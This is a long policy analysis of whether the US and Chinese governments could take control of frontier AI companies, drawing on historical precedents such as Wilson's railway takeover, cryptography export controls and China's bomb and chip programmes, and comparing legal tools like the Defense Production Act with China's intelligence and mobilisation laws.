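By late 1917, loaded freight cars had jammed the lines around the eastern ports, and the competing railway companies could not coordinate well enough to clear them. President Woodrow Wilson took over the railways on December 28, using a 1916 law that let the president take charge of transport in wartime. The companies still legally owned their lines, but the government ran them as one network and paid the companies rent based on their average income over the previous three years.

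In August 1918 the Postmaster General took control of the US telephone system. Managers at AT&T, the dominant telephone company, kept running its network. The government paid the company a fee of 4.5% of its revenue and soon approved higher charges for callers.

The US government did not keep control of the railways and telephones for long. William McAdoo, who ran the railways for the government, asked Congress for five more years of control, and the railway unions campaigned for permanent public ownership. Congress refused both. The telephones went back to their owners in August 1919 and the railways in March 1920, after federal control had cost taxpayers more than $1 billion.

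President Wilson's takeover of the railroads in 1917 counts against the idea that American institutions would prevent a takeover of AI. An elected president took control of one of the country's largest industries almost overnight, and American institutions ended that control only later. Wilson had legal authority for the takeover, which Truman lacked when he seized the steel mills in 1952 and lost in the Supreme Court.

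However, railways and telephones were mature technologies. The government had to keep trains running for two years, and it did not need new railway technology to win the war. A government that took over AI companies would have to keep them innovating, or it would soon fall behind foreign competitors.

### The attempt to contain cryptography

For decades, governments had the best codes. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography, which allows two people who have never met to exchange secret messages. GCHQ kept the discovery secret, but in 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the same idea, which they had worked out independently.

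*Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, an Oxford doctoral thesis (Leung, 2019), describes how the US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to control cryptography research. The agency pressed researchers to withdraw papers, introduced a voluntary scheme for reviewing papers before publication, and used a law on secret inventions to seize patents. By the 1980s it had largely given up on controlling research and was concentrating on commercial products. It lobbied for weak technical standards, while the government restricted exports of strong encryption.

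For much of the 1990s, US companies could easily export encryption products only if they used short keys, often of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and a computer can try them one after another. In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley used a network of 250 computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would have taken about 3 × 10²⁶ times as long. The weakness of short keys gave foreign customers a reason to buy from companies outside the United States.

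The US government also failed to stop people from copying encryption software. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP, which was soon used around the world. The government investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. His supporters printed the source code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers abroad scanned it back into computers. The government also proposed a chip, called Clipper, that would encrypt calls while officials kept a copy of the key, but almost nobody wanted it. In another case, federal courts ruled that source code was a form of speech, and in January 2000 the government lifted most of its export restrictions.

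Leung found that companies with well-known consumer brands resisted the government in public, while less visible service providers and security companies often cooperated. So a government that can't keep a technology to itself may still get what it wants from some of the companies that supply it.

### Military technologies that stayed private

Sceptics of an AI Manhattan Project point out that atomic energy is the exception. Weapons factories run on electricity, bombers need jet engines, and nearly every modern weapon depends on computers, yet the US government nationalised none of these industries. It did not need to, because it could buy power, engines and computers from private companies and keep only the last steps secret, such as the design of a particular bomber. If AI is a general input like electricity, the military can buy it in the same way.

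The argument works better for the United States than elsewhere. Britain nationalised Power Jets (jet pioneer Frank Whittle's company) in 1944, the electricity industry in 1948, and the engine maker Rolls-Royce in 1971. The motives were mostly economic; Rolls-Royce, for example, had gone bankrupt. But governments do sometimes take over general-purpose technologies, including for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

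The comparison with electricity also depends on how much work it takes to make a general AI model useful to a military. Electricity is useless as a weapon until somebody uses it to manufacture something like a tank. If soldiers can use a model only by combining it with secret data and special equipment, the government can guard the data and equipment and leave the model unrestricted. But if the model can plan and carry out a devastating cyberattack by itself, it is closer to a finished weapon, and the government has a reason to guard the model too.

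### Leung's comparison of three technologies

In her thesis, Leung looked for a pattern in how governments, companies and researchers struggle over a "strategic general purpose technology", meaning one with great economic value, importance for national security and many different uses. She rated seven candidates on these properties and chose aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography, which had the best overall scores. She excluded nuclear technology, the case people most often compare with AI, because it has few uses. She also excluded microprocessors because she rated their relevance to security as low, which looks odd now that advanced chips are a main target of US export controls.

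The thesis describes a three-phase model. While a technology is emerging, the government pays for most of the research. Companies then commercialise it and become the main source of money and innovation. Later, a foreign rival or a new danger leads the government to try to regain influence, mostly through legislation. Leung compared this model with the American history of each technology, using laws, speeches, company reports and other scholars' work.

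The model makes seven predictions about relations between the three groups, which gives 21 comparisons across the three technologies. By Leung's own scoring, 16 matched the predictions. In all three cases the government came to depend on commercial products and used export controls to keep companies from spreading the technology abroad. The predictions about protest were the least accurate, as cryptography was the only case in which companies faced a public backlash for selling to the state.

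Aerospace fitted the model least well, because the government kept its influence for longer. Nearly all aerospace companies needed government contracts to survive, including newer ones such as SpaceX, while biotechnology and cryptography companies earned most of their money elsewhere. A government's importance as a customer may therefore be a better guide to its power over an industry than whether it paid for the original research.

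Leung predicted in 2019 that AI companies would face more legal restrictions, particularly export controls, and more pressure to serve national defence. She expected some to refuse military work and others to accept it willingly. Export controls have since become one of Washington's main tools, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the kind of conflict she predicted. She also expected AI researchers to lose influence as companies came to control more of the funding.

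The model's fit with history, 16 out of 21, is weaker evidence than it seems because Leung refined the model while studying the same cases. The cases are also all American, so they can't show how a one-party state would behave. She accepts that AI could be an exception, either because one company might become rich enough to resist the state or because rivalry with China might help the US government organise its industry more effectively than in the past.

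### China's bomb and satellite

Mao Zedong decided in January 1955 to build nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union at first supplied equipment, training and experts, but in 1959 it refused to deliver a promised sample bomb and withdrew its experts a year later. China nevertheless tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, and launched a satellite in April 1970. The historians John Lewis and Xue Litai estimated the cost of the first bomb at 10.7 billion yuan, about two years of China's defence budget at the time. The government spent part of this during a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

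China's government had about as much control at home as a government can have. No private industry was left to object, the state assigned scientists to remote sites, and from 1962 a committee under Premier Zhou Enlai could give orders to all the ministries involved.

A state without independent institutions can concentrate its resources on a project, but nobody can stop its leaders from damaging that project. The programme suffered such damage during the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies within the Party and society. In 1968 a mob beat the rocket scientist Yao Tongbin to death, and Zhao Jiuzhang, who had led the early planning of the satellite, killed himself. Zhou had to draw up a list of scientists for the army to protect.

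The programme made China the fifth country to test a nuclear weapon, but its arsenal was small and it did not become the leader in the field. Other countries had already proved that the bomb could work, and catching up with a known design is easier than staying at the forefront of a technology that keeps advancing.

### China's chip funds

Semiconductors are a frontier of that kind, and spending has achieved less there. In 2014 China's government created a national chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund. The Ministry of Finance was the largest shareholder, alongside a state bank and state companies. The fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, or about 687 billion yuan (nearly $100 billion) in total. Local governments added much more.

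The Chinese government wanted China to make 40% of the chips it needed by 2020 and 70% by 2025. The market research company IC Insights estimated that factories in China met about 16% of the country's demand in 2020, and that Chinese-owned companies met only 6%. Even so, YMTC, a memory maker that the fund had backed from the start, was close to the best foreign producers by 2022. In 2023 SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, produced an advanced phone processor for Huawei, about five years after the Taiwanese company TSMC reached the same generation of chip technology.

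There were also expensive failures. In Wuhan, a company called HSMC planned to invest 128 billion yuan and hired a former senior executive of TSMC, but ran out of money before it had sold any chips. Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed group that had tried to become an industry leader through acquisitions, defaulted on its bonds in 2020. In 2022, anti-corruption investigators detained the Big Fund's president, Ding Wenwu, and several other people connected with the fund. In 2025, a court gave Tsinghua Unigroup's former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, a suspended death sentence for corruption.

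China developed the bomb and its chip industry under the same political system, so the difference in results probably has more to do with the technologies. The army needed a few bombs and would pay almost any price for them, whereas a chipmaker has to produce millions of chips cheaply, improve them every couple of years and obtain machines from suppliers in several countries. US export controls made this harder from 2022, but also gave Chinese customers a reason to buy from domestic suppliers.

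The best AI model soon becomes an ordinary one, and in this respect frontier AI is more like chips than nuclear weapons. The Chinese government can make companies obey, as it did with internet companies from 2020, but forcing them to obey doesn't make their chips or models better. State funding can help, however, and the chipmakers SMIC and YMTC would probably be much weaker without it.

### How far the nuclear analogy holds

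In May 2026 the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett argued for nationalising parts of the AI industry, partly because AI, like nuclear technology, can do both great good and great harm. The Business Times' *Who should own AI?* replies that a government can restrict access to uranium but not to code that has already spread to researchers and laptops around the world. It concedes that the comparison partly holds for the most capable models. How well the comparison holds varies a lot between features of the two technologies.

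Only 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope needed for a bomb, and separating it took enormous plants that were hard to hide. Advanced AI chips are a good analogy in that they are also hard to make, and training a frontier model takes very many of them. But chips are used throughout the economy, whereas hardly anyone outside the government had a use for enriched uranium in 1946. Chips also go out of date within years, while plutonium lasts for millennia. Cutting off a rival's supply is therefore more useful with chips, because the rival's existing stock soon loses value.

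In 1946 the US government was the only buyer of atomic energy, whereas AI companies sell mainly to businesses and the public. If Leung is right about aerospace, this gives the government less power over AI companies than over makers of rockets or warheads.

The United States made the Manhattan Project secret before the public had heard of an atomic bomb. AI researchers published their methods for decades, so a government could classify new discoveries but not the methods already in textbooks.

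Secrecy also affects whether governments can check on each other. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's conventional forces. But military and civilian AI are so similar, and AI is used in so many systems, that an inspector might have to see a country's algorithms and data to tell them apart. They add that governments can sometimes make military and civilian uses of a technology easier to distinguish. The United States and the Soviet Union at first deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways, but later put the missiles in underground silos and left the space rockets above ground.

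**Private capital.** The government paid for the Manhattan Project, at a cost of about $2 billion, so it had few investors to compensate when it claimed the whole nuclear field. Private investors paid for most of today's frontier AI. To own it, the US government would have to buy them out at enormous cost. It could instead control the companies without owning them, as Wilson did with the railways.

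The analogy with nuclear weapons is weakest on ease of copying. Fuchs gave Moscow a description of the bomb, but Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and produce plutonium. Stolen weights are the finished product, and the owner may not notice the theft because the original is still there. Once weights have leaked, a government is in much the same position as the NSA was in after PGP was released.

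### What a few cases can show

A single case can refute a claim that something is impossible. The American railways show that a president can take over a huge private industry with the consent of Congress, and nuclear weapons show that a democracy can keep a technology under state control for 80 years. China's chip funds show that a government with great power over its companies can spend heavily and still miss its targets.

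We can't use these cases to estimate how often such attempts succeed, because they aren't a random sample of the technologies governments have wanted to control. People who expect a national AI project usually cite the atomic bomb, and people who doubt it cite electricity or cryptography. Adding more cases might not remove the bias, because we know much less about the attempts that worked best. GCHQ's discovery of public-key cryptography became public only in 1997, but secrecy had already failed because researchers at Stanford had made the same discovery. If a government has suppressed an invention that nobody else has made, we can't include that case in any comparison.

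It is also hard to separate the effect of the technology from that of the wartime emergency, because Wilson acted during one war and the Army built the bomb during another. The US government tried to contain cryptography without a war to justify harsher measures, and might have gone further during one.

None of these technologies could do research to improve itself. The Soviet Union caught up in four years partly because the American bombs of 1949 were not vastly better than those of 1945. If AI speeds up its own development as much as some of the models in the previous section allow, a four-year monopoly could have very different consequences, and no historical case lets us estimate them.

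## What the law lets each government do

Wilson could take over the railways because Congress had passed a law allowing it, and the US government's power over industry still depends heavily on what Congress has authorised. Chinese law also gives officials broad powers over companies, and some of these powers look much like the American ones on paper. The two countries differ more in what happens when a company objects.

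### The steel seizure case

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills so that they would keep supplying weapons factories. The companies sued, and on June 2, 55 days after the order, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. No statute authorised the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a proposal to let presidents seize plants in labour disputes.

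Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion contains the test that courts still use:

1. If Congress has authorised the president's action, his power is at its greatest, and he usually wins.
2. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he can rely only on his own constitutional authority. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the result may depend on events.
3. If the action goes against the will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb". He wins only if the Constitution gives him the power and Congress cannot take it away.

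Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. A lawsuit over AI would probably be about which category the president's order belonged to, because the statutes he might cite are old and broad, and Congress wrote them with factories in mind.

### The Defense Production Act

A president would most likely cite the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 to supply the Korean War. National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* quotes Phil Gramm, a former chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, calling it "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law". Part of this reputation is out of date. The original Act also let the president requisition property and control wages and prices, but Congress let those powers lapse in 1953.

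The priority order is the power that the government uses most. The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* lets the president require a company to accept orders that he considers necessary for national defence and to fill them before any others. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) explains that an AI company would have to supply the government first, with the same product that it sells to everyone else. The government already uses priority orders to buy software. Deliberate refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is too small to deter a large AI company, though the prison term might deter its executives.

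The allocation power is broader and much less tested. It lets the president distribute materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks national defence requires. During the Korean War, officials used it to ration copper and aluminium between military and civilian factories. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, found that presidents have barely used it since.

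The statute contains two limits that would matter for AI. It excludes employment contracts, so a president could order a company to deliver a model but could not order its researchers to stay and build the next one. The president also cannot control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market without first finding that it is scarce and essential, and that the military cannot otherwise get enough without causing appreciable hardship to civilians. Chips are clearly a material, but it is harder to say whether rented computing time is one.

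Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act can force a company to make something new. Suppose the Pentagon wants a model without the developer's ban on mass surveillance. The government could argue that it is asking for the same product on different terms, and the allocation power does mention conditions. The company could argue that its rules of use are part of the service and that it sells no version without them. By default, the regulations let companies reject orders for things they do not supply. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government. An order to retrain the model to stop refusing such work looks much more like a demand for a new product. It would also raise the unsettled question of whether a developer's training decisions are speech.

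Courts have reasons to read the Act narrowly. Under the major questions doctrine, they doubt that Congress would grant vast powers in vague language, and the Supreme Court recently used this reasoning against President Trump's emergency tariffs. In 2016 a federal magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone, although that case concerned a much weaker statute. According to Joel Dodge, a lawyer quoted in Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), no government has ever used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service or to make it produce something it considers unsafe.

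A House committee voted 25–16 against an amendment that would have stopped agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to allow uses of their technology that could harm Americans (Nextgov, *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*, 2026). A president might cite this vote in court, but it would probably not help him much under Jackson's test, because one committee does not speak for Congress.

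The Act also expires regularly. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and at least two lapses in the past 40 years. One lapse lasted from October 1990 to August 1991, covering the whole of the Gulf War. Most of the Act was due to expire again on September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), drafted in August for a stopgap funding law, moved the date to December 11. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the stopgap passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48, and that the president signed it in early September.

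A House bill would extend the Act to 2031 and allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A committee approved it 41–0 in April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). This limit would be weaker than it sounds, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves and dozens are usually in force.

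### Emergency powers and export controls

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. He must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He could use this law to cut an AI company off from foreign investors, customers or suppliers, but not to run the company. The law lets him confiscate property only from foreigners, and only during armed hostilities or after an attack.

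The 1977 law also has an exception for information. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. A company that published a model's weights could argue that the exception covers them too, but no court has settled whether it does.

Export control law is probably the faster tool. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends software or technology abroad, and it can do so for a single company by letter. Showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in California counts as exporting it to that employee's country, which matters a great deal to laboratories with many foreign researchers. Congress also exempted most of these decisions from the usual court review of government agencies, though companies can still challenge a decision as unconstitutional.

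Power over exports can become power over domestic use, because a company that cannot reliably tell its foreign users from its American ones may have to switch a model off for everybody. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026) mentions an export control order that shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. But such an order can only stop a company from doing something, so the government cannot use it to make the company build a model for it.

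### Paying for what the government takes

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation", which normally means the market price. In a 1984 case about the chemicals company Monsanto, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets count as property. The weights of an unreleased model would very likely count too.

Buying a laboratory worth, say, $500 billion would cost about 16 times the $30.4 billion that the Defense Department requested for all Defense Production Act spending in fiscal year 2027. But the government does not have to pay before it takes the company. If a statute authorises the taking, the owners can sue for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims, and a standing fund for court judgments pays them, perhaps years later. The duty to pay therefore protects the shareholders' wealth more than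 the company's independence.

### How a president might merge the leading laboratories

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a US national project to develop advanced AI and control it worldwide. One of its open research questions is how such a project would bring in the country's other developers. American law allows the early steps of such a merger much more clearly than the later ones.

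A president could begin by asking companies to cooperate, though any company could refuse. The DPA lets competing companies make voluntary agreements to help national defence, and gives them a defence against federal and state antitrust lawsuits. Officials must consult the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission, and the Attorney General must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) describes a consortium of nuclear fuel companies, and CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports a similar plan for munitions makers. Laboratories could use such an agreement to share security methods and safety research, and perhaps to plan training runs together. This part of the Act does not expire, so it stays in force unless Congress acts to end it.

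The president could also set up a government programme to host the project. *A National AI Platform Takes Shape* (Szewczyk and Mechling, 2025) describes the Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order to combine the government's supercomputers, data and research. The White House compared it to the Manhattan Project. An executive order is enough to reorganise what the government already owns, but AI companies have most of the best chips and models.

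He could then become the laboratories' most important customer by placing very large priority orders. His legal position would be strong, but he would need money from Congress. The administration requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure as part of a $350 billion package, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Congress went into the November elections without agreeing on that package, and Democrats will control both chambers from January, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The stopgap law also bars the Defense Department from using its funds to start new programmes, with few exceptions, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*.

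Congress has less control over money when the law doesn't specify how to spend it. In 2025 it set aside $1 billion for purchases under the Defense Production Act without specifying what to buy. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the money was going to a gas pipeline, power lines and coal plants. A president could spend a similar fund on AI, though $1 billion would not buy much.

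The next step, taking computing power away from companies outside the project, would be much riskier legally. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the DPA might allow this and so produce "a de-facto ban on frontier training runs" elsewhere, but notes that lawyers dispute it. She quotes words about controlling the distribution of services and facilities in the marketplace, but in the statute these words come from a subsection on energy supplies, where they limit the president's power, which weakens that part of her argument. The argument would have to rest instead on the general allocation power, which is broadly worded. However, officials have never applied that power to an entire civilian industry's computing, and the major questions doctrine would be a serious obstacle.

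Actually merging the companies would mean putting their weights, data centres and staff under one command. The Defense Production Act (DPA) no longer allows the president to requisition them. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, which is still in force, lets him take possession of a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders. President George H. W. Bush relied on it, among other laws, to keep defence orders moving in January 1991, three months after the DPA lapsed. But the section covers articles and materials for the armed forces, and using it to seize a general-purpose AI model would require a very broad reading. Without a statute, the president would be in roughly the same position as Truman, whose seizure of the steel mills the Supreme Court ruled unlawful in 1952.

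A court could issue a temporary order within days. In 1952 this would have been enough, because a seized steel mill could be returned to its owner unchanged. But if officials copied a model's weights during the 55 days that the steel case took, a ruling could not erase what they had learned, and the company would have to trust that they had deleted every copy.

The president may not need to go this far. Baker writes that the mere possibility of legal compulsion is sometimes "sufficient leverage to achieve a result through consultation". De Mooy notes that, unless the government invokes the DPA, it has no statutory power to make developers submit models for the pre-release review that Trump ordered in June 2026. In De Mooy's account, companies seem to have complied because resisting would have harmed them more. An AI company that has large government contracts and needs export licences could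 give up a lot of independence without ever receiving an order it could challenge in court.

New legislation would remove most of these obstacles. If Congress passed a law for AI like the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the president would be acting with Congress's authorization, which is Jackson's first category, and the courts would mainly decide how much compensation the owners should get.

### State laws and proposals for new federal powers

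Several states already regulate frontier developers. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's SB 53 has required developers since January 2026 to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 1, 2027, to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

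These laws would make it harder to hide what a laboratory was doing, but they would not stop a federal takeover. Valid federal law overrides state law, and states cannot regulate the federal government's own operations. States have other ways to slow a merger. They write the corporate law under which shareholders approve mergers, and OpenAI had to negotiate conditions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California before it restructured in 2025. They also decide whether to grant many of the permits for data centres and power lines. The Supreme Court has held that the federal government cannot order state officials to carry out its programmes.

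In Congress, the proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing. De Mooy reports that it would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Dario Amodei (2026) opposes a general pause, but in November he proposed stricter rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

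David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). His worry is reasonable, since a rich company can meet expensive requirements more easily than a new competitor can. With fewer competitors, the government would also have fewer companies to control.

Giving officials the power to block training would be a large change in American law. They could refuse permission until a laboratory changed its plans, though they could not choose what it builds. How much control they gained would depend on details such as whether they had to publish their reasons, whether permission became automatic after a deadline, and whether a court could overrule them.

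### What Chinese law requires of companies

People most often cite Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts" in accordance with law (China Law Translate's translation). Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for this help, and Article 17 lets their staff requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings if necessary. The 2015 National Security Law adds a duty to give the police, state security agencies and the military "necessary support and assistance".

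An intelligence officer could use these laws to ask an AI company for customer data or a copy of its weights. They do not mention choosing the company's managers or deciding what it researches, so they are weaker evidence of centralised control than many people assume. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 comes closer to letting the government take over a company. Once the standing committee of the national legislature decides to mobilise, the authorities can requisition civilian resources, and no organisation may refuse. The law provides for compensation, but a company could do little to make the government pay it.

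A dispute about Huawei concerned how much the exact wording of Chinese law matters. In 2018 the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun argued, in a declaration submitted to American regulators, that no Chinese law required an equipment maker to plant software for spying. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied that the important question was whether a company could refuse a demand from the Party or the security agencies, whatever the statute said. He saw no institution that would protect a company that refused. Clarke's argument is convincing about individual demands, but it does not follow that officials make such demands often, or that they could run a frontier laboratory well by making them.

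China's Company Law also gives the Communist Party a place inside companies. Article 18 requires companies to set up Party organisations under the Party's constitution and to provide the "necessary conditions" for their activities. That constitution requires an organisation wherever there are at least three Party members. In state-funded companies, Article 170 gives the Party organisation a leading role and has it discuss major business decisions. In private companies, the Party's constitution gives it the weaker role of guiding and supervising the company's compliance with the law. Most Chinese frontier developers are private. A Party organisation in one of them can pass on what officials want, but this law, unlike a golden share, gives it no vote on the board.

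China's AI-specific rules mainly cover services offered to the public. Mint lists binding rules on recommendation algorithms from 2022, synthetic voices and faces from early 2023, generative AI from August 2023, and the labelling of AI-generated content from September 2025. Under Article 17 of the generative AI rules, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, companies wait for their registration to be approved. Mint cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment as saying that testing requirements initially delayed some launches and drove some companies away from generative AI.

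Article 2 of China's generative AI rules exempts companies that research and develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a company can train a model and use it internally without registering it. Amodei's proposal would give the US government a power over training that these rules do not give Beijing, although Beijing has proposed rules on AI exports and can put pressure on companies by other means.

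### Why Chinese courts offer little protection

China's constitution protects lawful private property and requires compensation when the state takes it. It also says courts shall judge cases free from interference by government bodies or individuals. But Party committees oversee the courts and judges' careers, and the legislature's standing committee, not the courts, interprets the constitution. A Chinese judge therefore could not strike down an order from the head of state for exceeding his constitutional powers, as the US Supreme Court did in 1952.

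People and companies sue Chinese officials, usually local ones, and sometimes win. The Administrative Litigation Law allows suits over unlawful fines, seizures and licence refusals. These suits can help the central government by exposing local officials who ignore its rules. But the law excludes acts of state in defence and foreign affairs. Article 24 of the 2021 Data Security Law also makes the results of national security reviews of data handling final, and these decisions could easily affect AI companies.

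An American company can bring a constitutional claim before a judge whom the president cannot dismiss, as Anthropic has done. Such a company can still lose, and Congress sometimes keeps judges out too, as it did by exempting export controls from ordinary review. The right to sue helps most against a formal order and much less against informal pressure, which in both countries may never produce a document that a court could examine.

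### Veto players

The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for a person or institution whose agreement is needed to change policy. The more veto players there are, and the more they disagree, the harder policy is to change. In the United States, a law to nationalise AI would need a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature, and the courts could still strike down parts of it. In China, the legislature has never rejected a bill that the Party leadership put before it, so the veto players are all within the leadership. Xi Jinping has filled the leadership with allies, so he may be the only veto player.

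American institutions make it hard to pass a nationalisation law, but they would also make it hard to undo a takeover under the Defense Production Act (DPA), so they may not prevent centralised control. Veto players protect whatever policy is already in place, and a president can change that policy first by acting under an old statute. Congress would then have to pass a law to stop him, which he could veto. Overriding the veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

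An expiry date reverses this advantage, because the president loses most of his DPA powers unless Congress agrees to extend them. He also needs Congress to approve funding. Democratic majorities could not easily repeal an emergency order in 2027, but they could refuse to pay for a national AI project. The short extensions of the DPA are therefore a stronger check on the president than they appear, at least for a project that takes years.

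### Bargaining inside the Chinese state

A country with one veto player can still have trouble carrying out its decisions. *Policy Making in China* (1988), Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg's study of energy projects such as the Three Gorges Dam, found that power below the top leadership was divided among ministries and provinces. Many of these had the same official rank and could not give each other orders, so officials had to bargain for money and cooperation. The dam would stand in Hubei and flood part of Sichuan, so the two provinces wanted different things, and the ministries for water, electricity and transport had their own interests. Agreements took years, and central orders often became weaker as they passed down. This account became known as fragmented authoritarianism.

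Xi has centralised power a great deal since then. In 2018 the Party turned several coordinating groups into permanent commissions, including one on cyberspace that Xi chairs, and in 2023 it created a central commission for science and technology. The legislature removed the presidential term limit in 2018. Xi's anti-corruption campaign has also made it dangerous for officials to be seen resisting the centre.

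Yet the generative AI rules went through something like the old process. In April 2023, the cyberspace regulator published a strict draft that would have required training data and generated content to be true and accurate. Companies and academics objected. Three months later, the regulator and six other agencies issued a final version that asked companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy and added the exemption for research. Agencies with an interest in economic growth apparently helped weaken a rule written by the agency responsible for control.

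So Lieberthal and Oksenberg's account is out of date mainly on matters where Xi has taken a clear position, and it still describes much of the rest. China's plan for AI agents and other new intelligent devices to reach a penetration rate above 90% by 2030 depends on thousands of local officials, who can exaggerate their results or spend the money badly, as some did with chips. An order to a handful of AI companies to stop publishing their weights would be much easier to enforce, because the government would have few companies to watch and provinces would have little to bargain over. Chinese centralisation is therefore likely to be most effective at stopping things and least effective at getting a whole industry to innovate the way the leadership wants.

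### Powers, checks and untested points

| Country | Power | What it allows | Main check | Untested point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | DPA priority orders | Government orders go first | Congress's money and the Act's expiry date | Whether a developer's rules of use are part of its product |
| United States | DPA allocation | Rationing of materials, services and facilities | Required findings; courts | Whether it covers an entire industry's computing |
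| United States | DPA voluntary agreements | Cooperation between rivals with an antitrust defence | Companies can refuse; Attorney General's finding | Use by frontier AI laboratories |
| United States | Emergency economic powers | Blocking of dealings with a foreign interest | Exception for information; courts | Whether model weights count as information |
| United States | Export controls | Licences for foreign customers and staff | Constitutional claims, but little ordinary court review | How far free speech protects published weights |
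| United States | Seizure of a company | Direct command of its property | *Youngstown*; duty to pay | Whether the 1948 law on plants reaches AI models |
| China | Intelligence and security laws | Demands for information and help | Internal approval; no independent court | Whether a company could openly refuse |
| China | Mobilisation law | Requisition of civilian resources | Formal decision by the legislature's standing committee | Use against an AI developer |
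| China | Registration of AI services | Veto over public release | Exemption for internal research; bargaining between agencies | How officials would treat a powerful model kept for internal use |
| China | Party organisations | A Party presence inside companies | No formal right to run a private company | How much they influence frontier research |

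## Who owns and votes in the AI companies

Many people who say that China's AI companies answer to the state mean that the state already has shares, a director or a Party committee in them. Company records, which cover much of this, show that the state has invested a lot of money in Chinese AI but has few votes at the leading start-ups. It has stronger formal rights at some of the big internet companies, even though it holds only a 1% stake in each of the relevant subsidiaries.

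### Tracing a share to its final owner

A share register lists a company's direct shareholders, many of which are funds or partnerships that belong to other investors. Look-through ownership is each final owner's total stake, including what they hold through these intermediaries. An analyst calculates it by multiplying the percentages along each chain of ownership, then adding the results for chains that lead to the same owner.

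The luggage maker Anhui Korrun, for example, has a small indirect stake in DeepSeek. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*, Korrun disclosed in July 2026 that a subsidiary had put 40 million yuan into a 2.9 billion yuan fund. The fund indirectly held 0.8265% of DeepSeek. The subsidiary's money was about 1.38% of the fund, so Korrun's look-through stake is 0.0114% (1.38% of 0.8265%).

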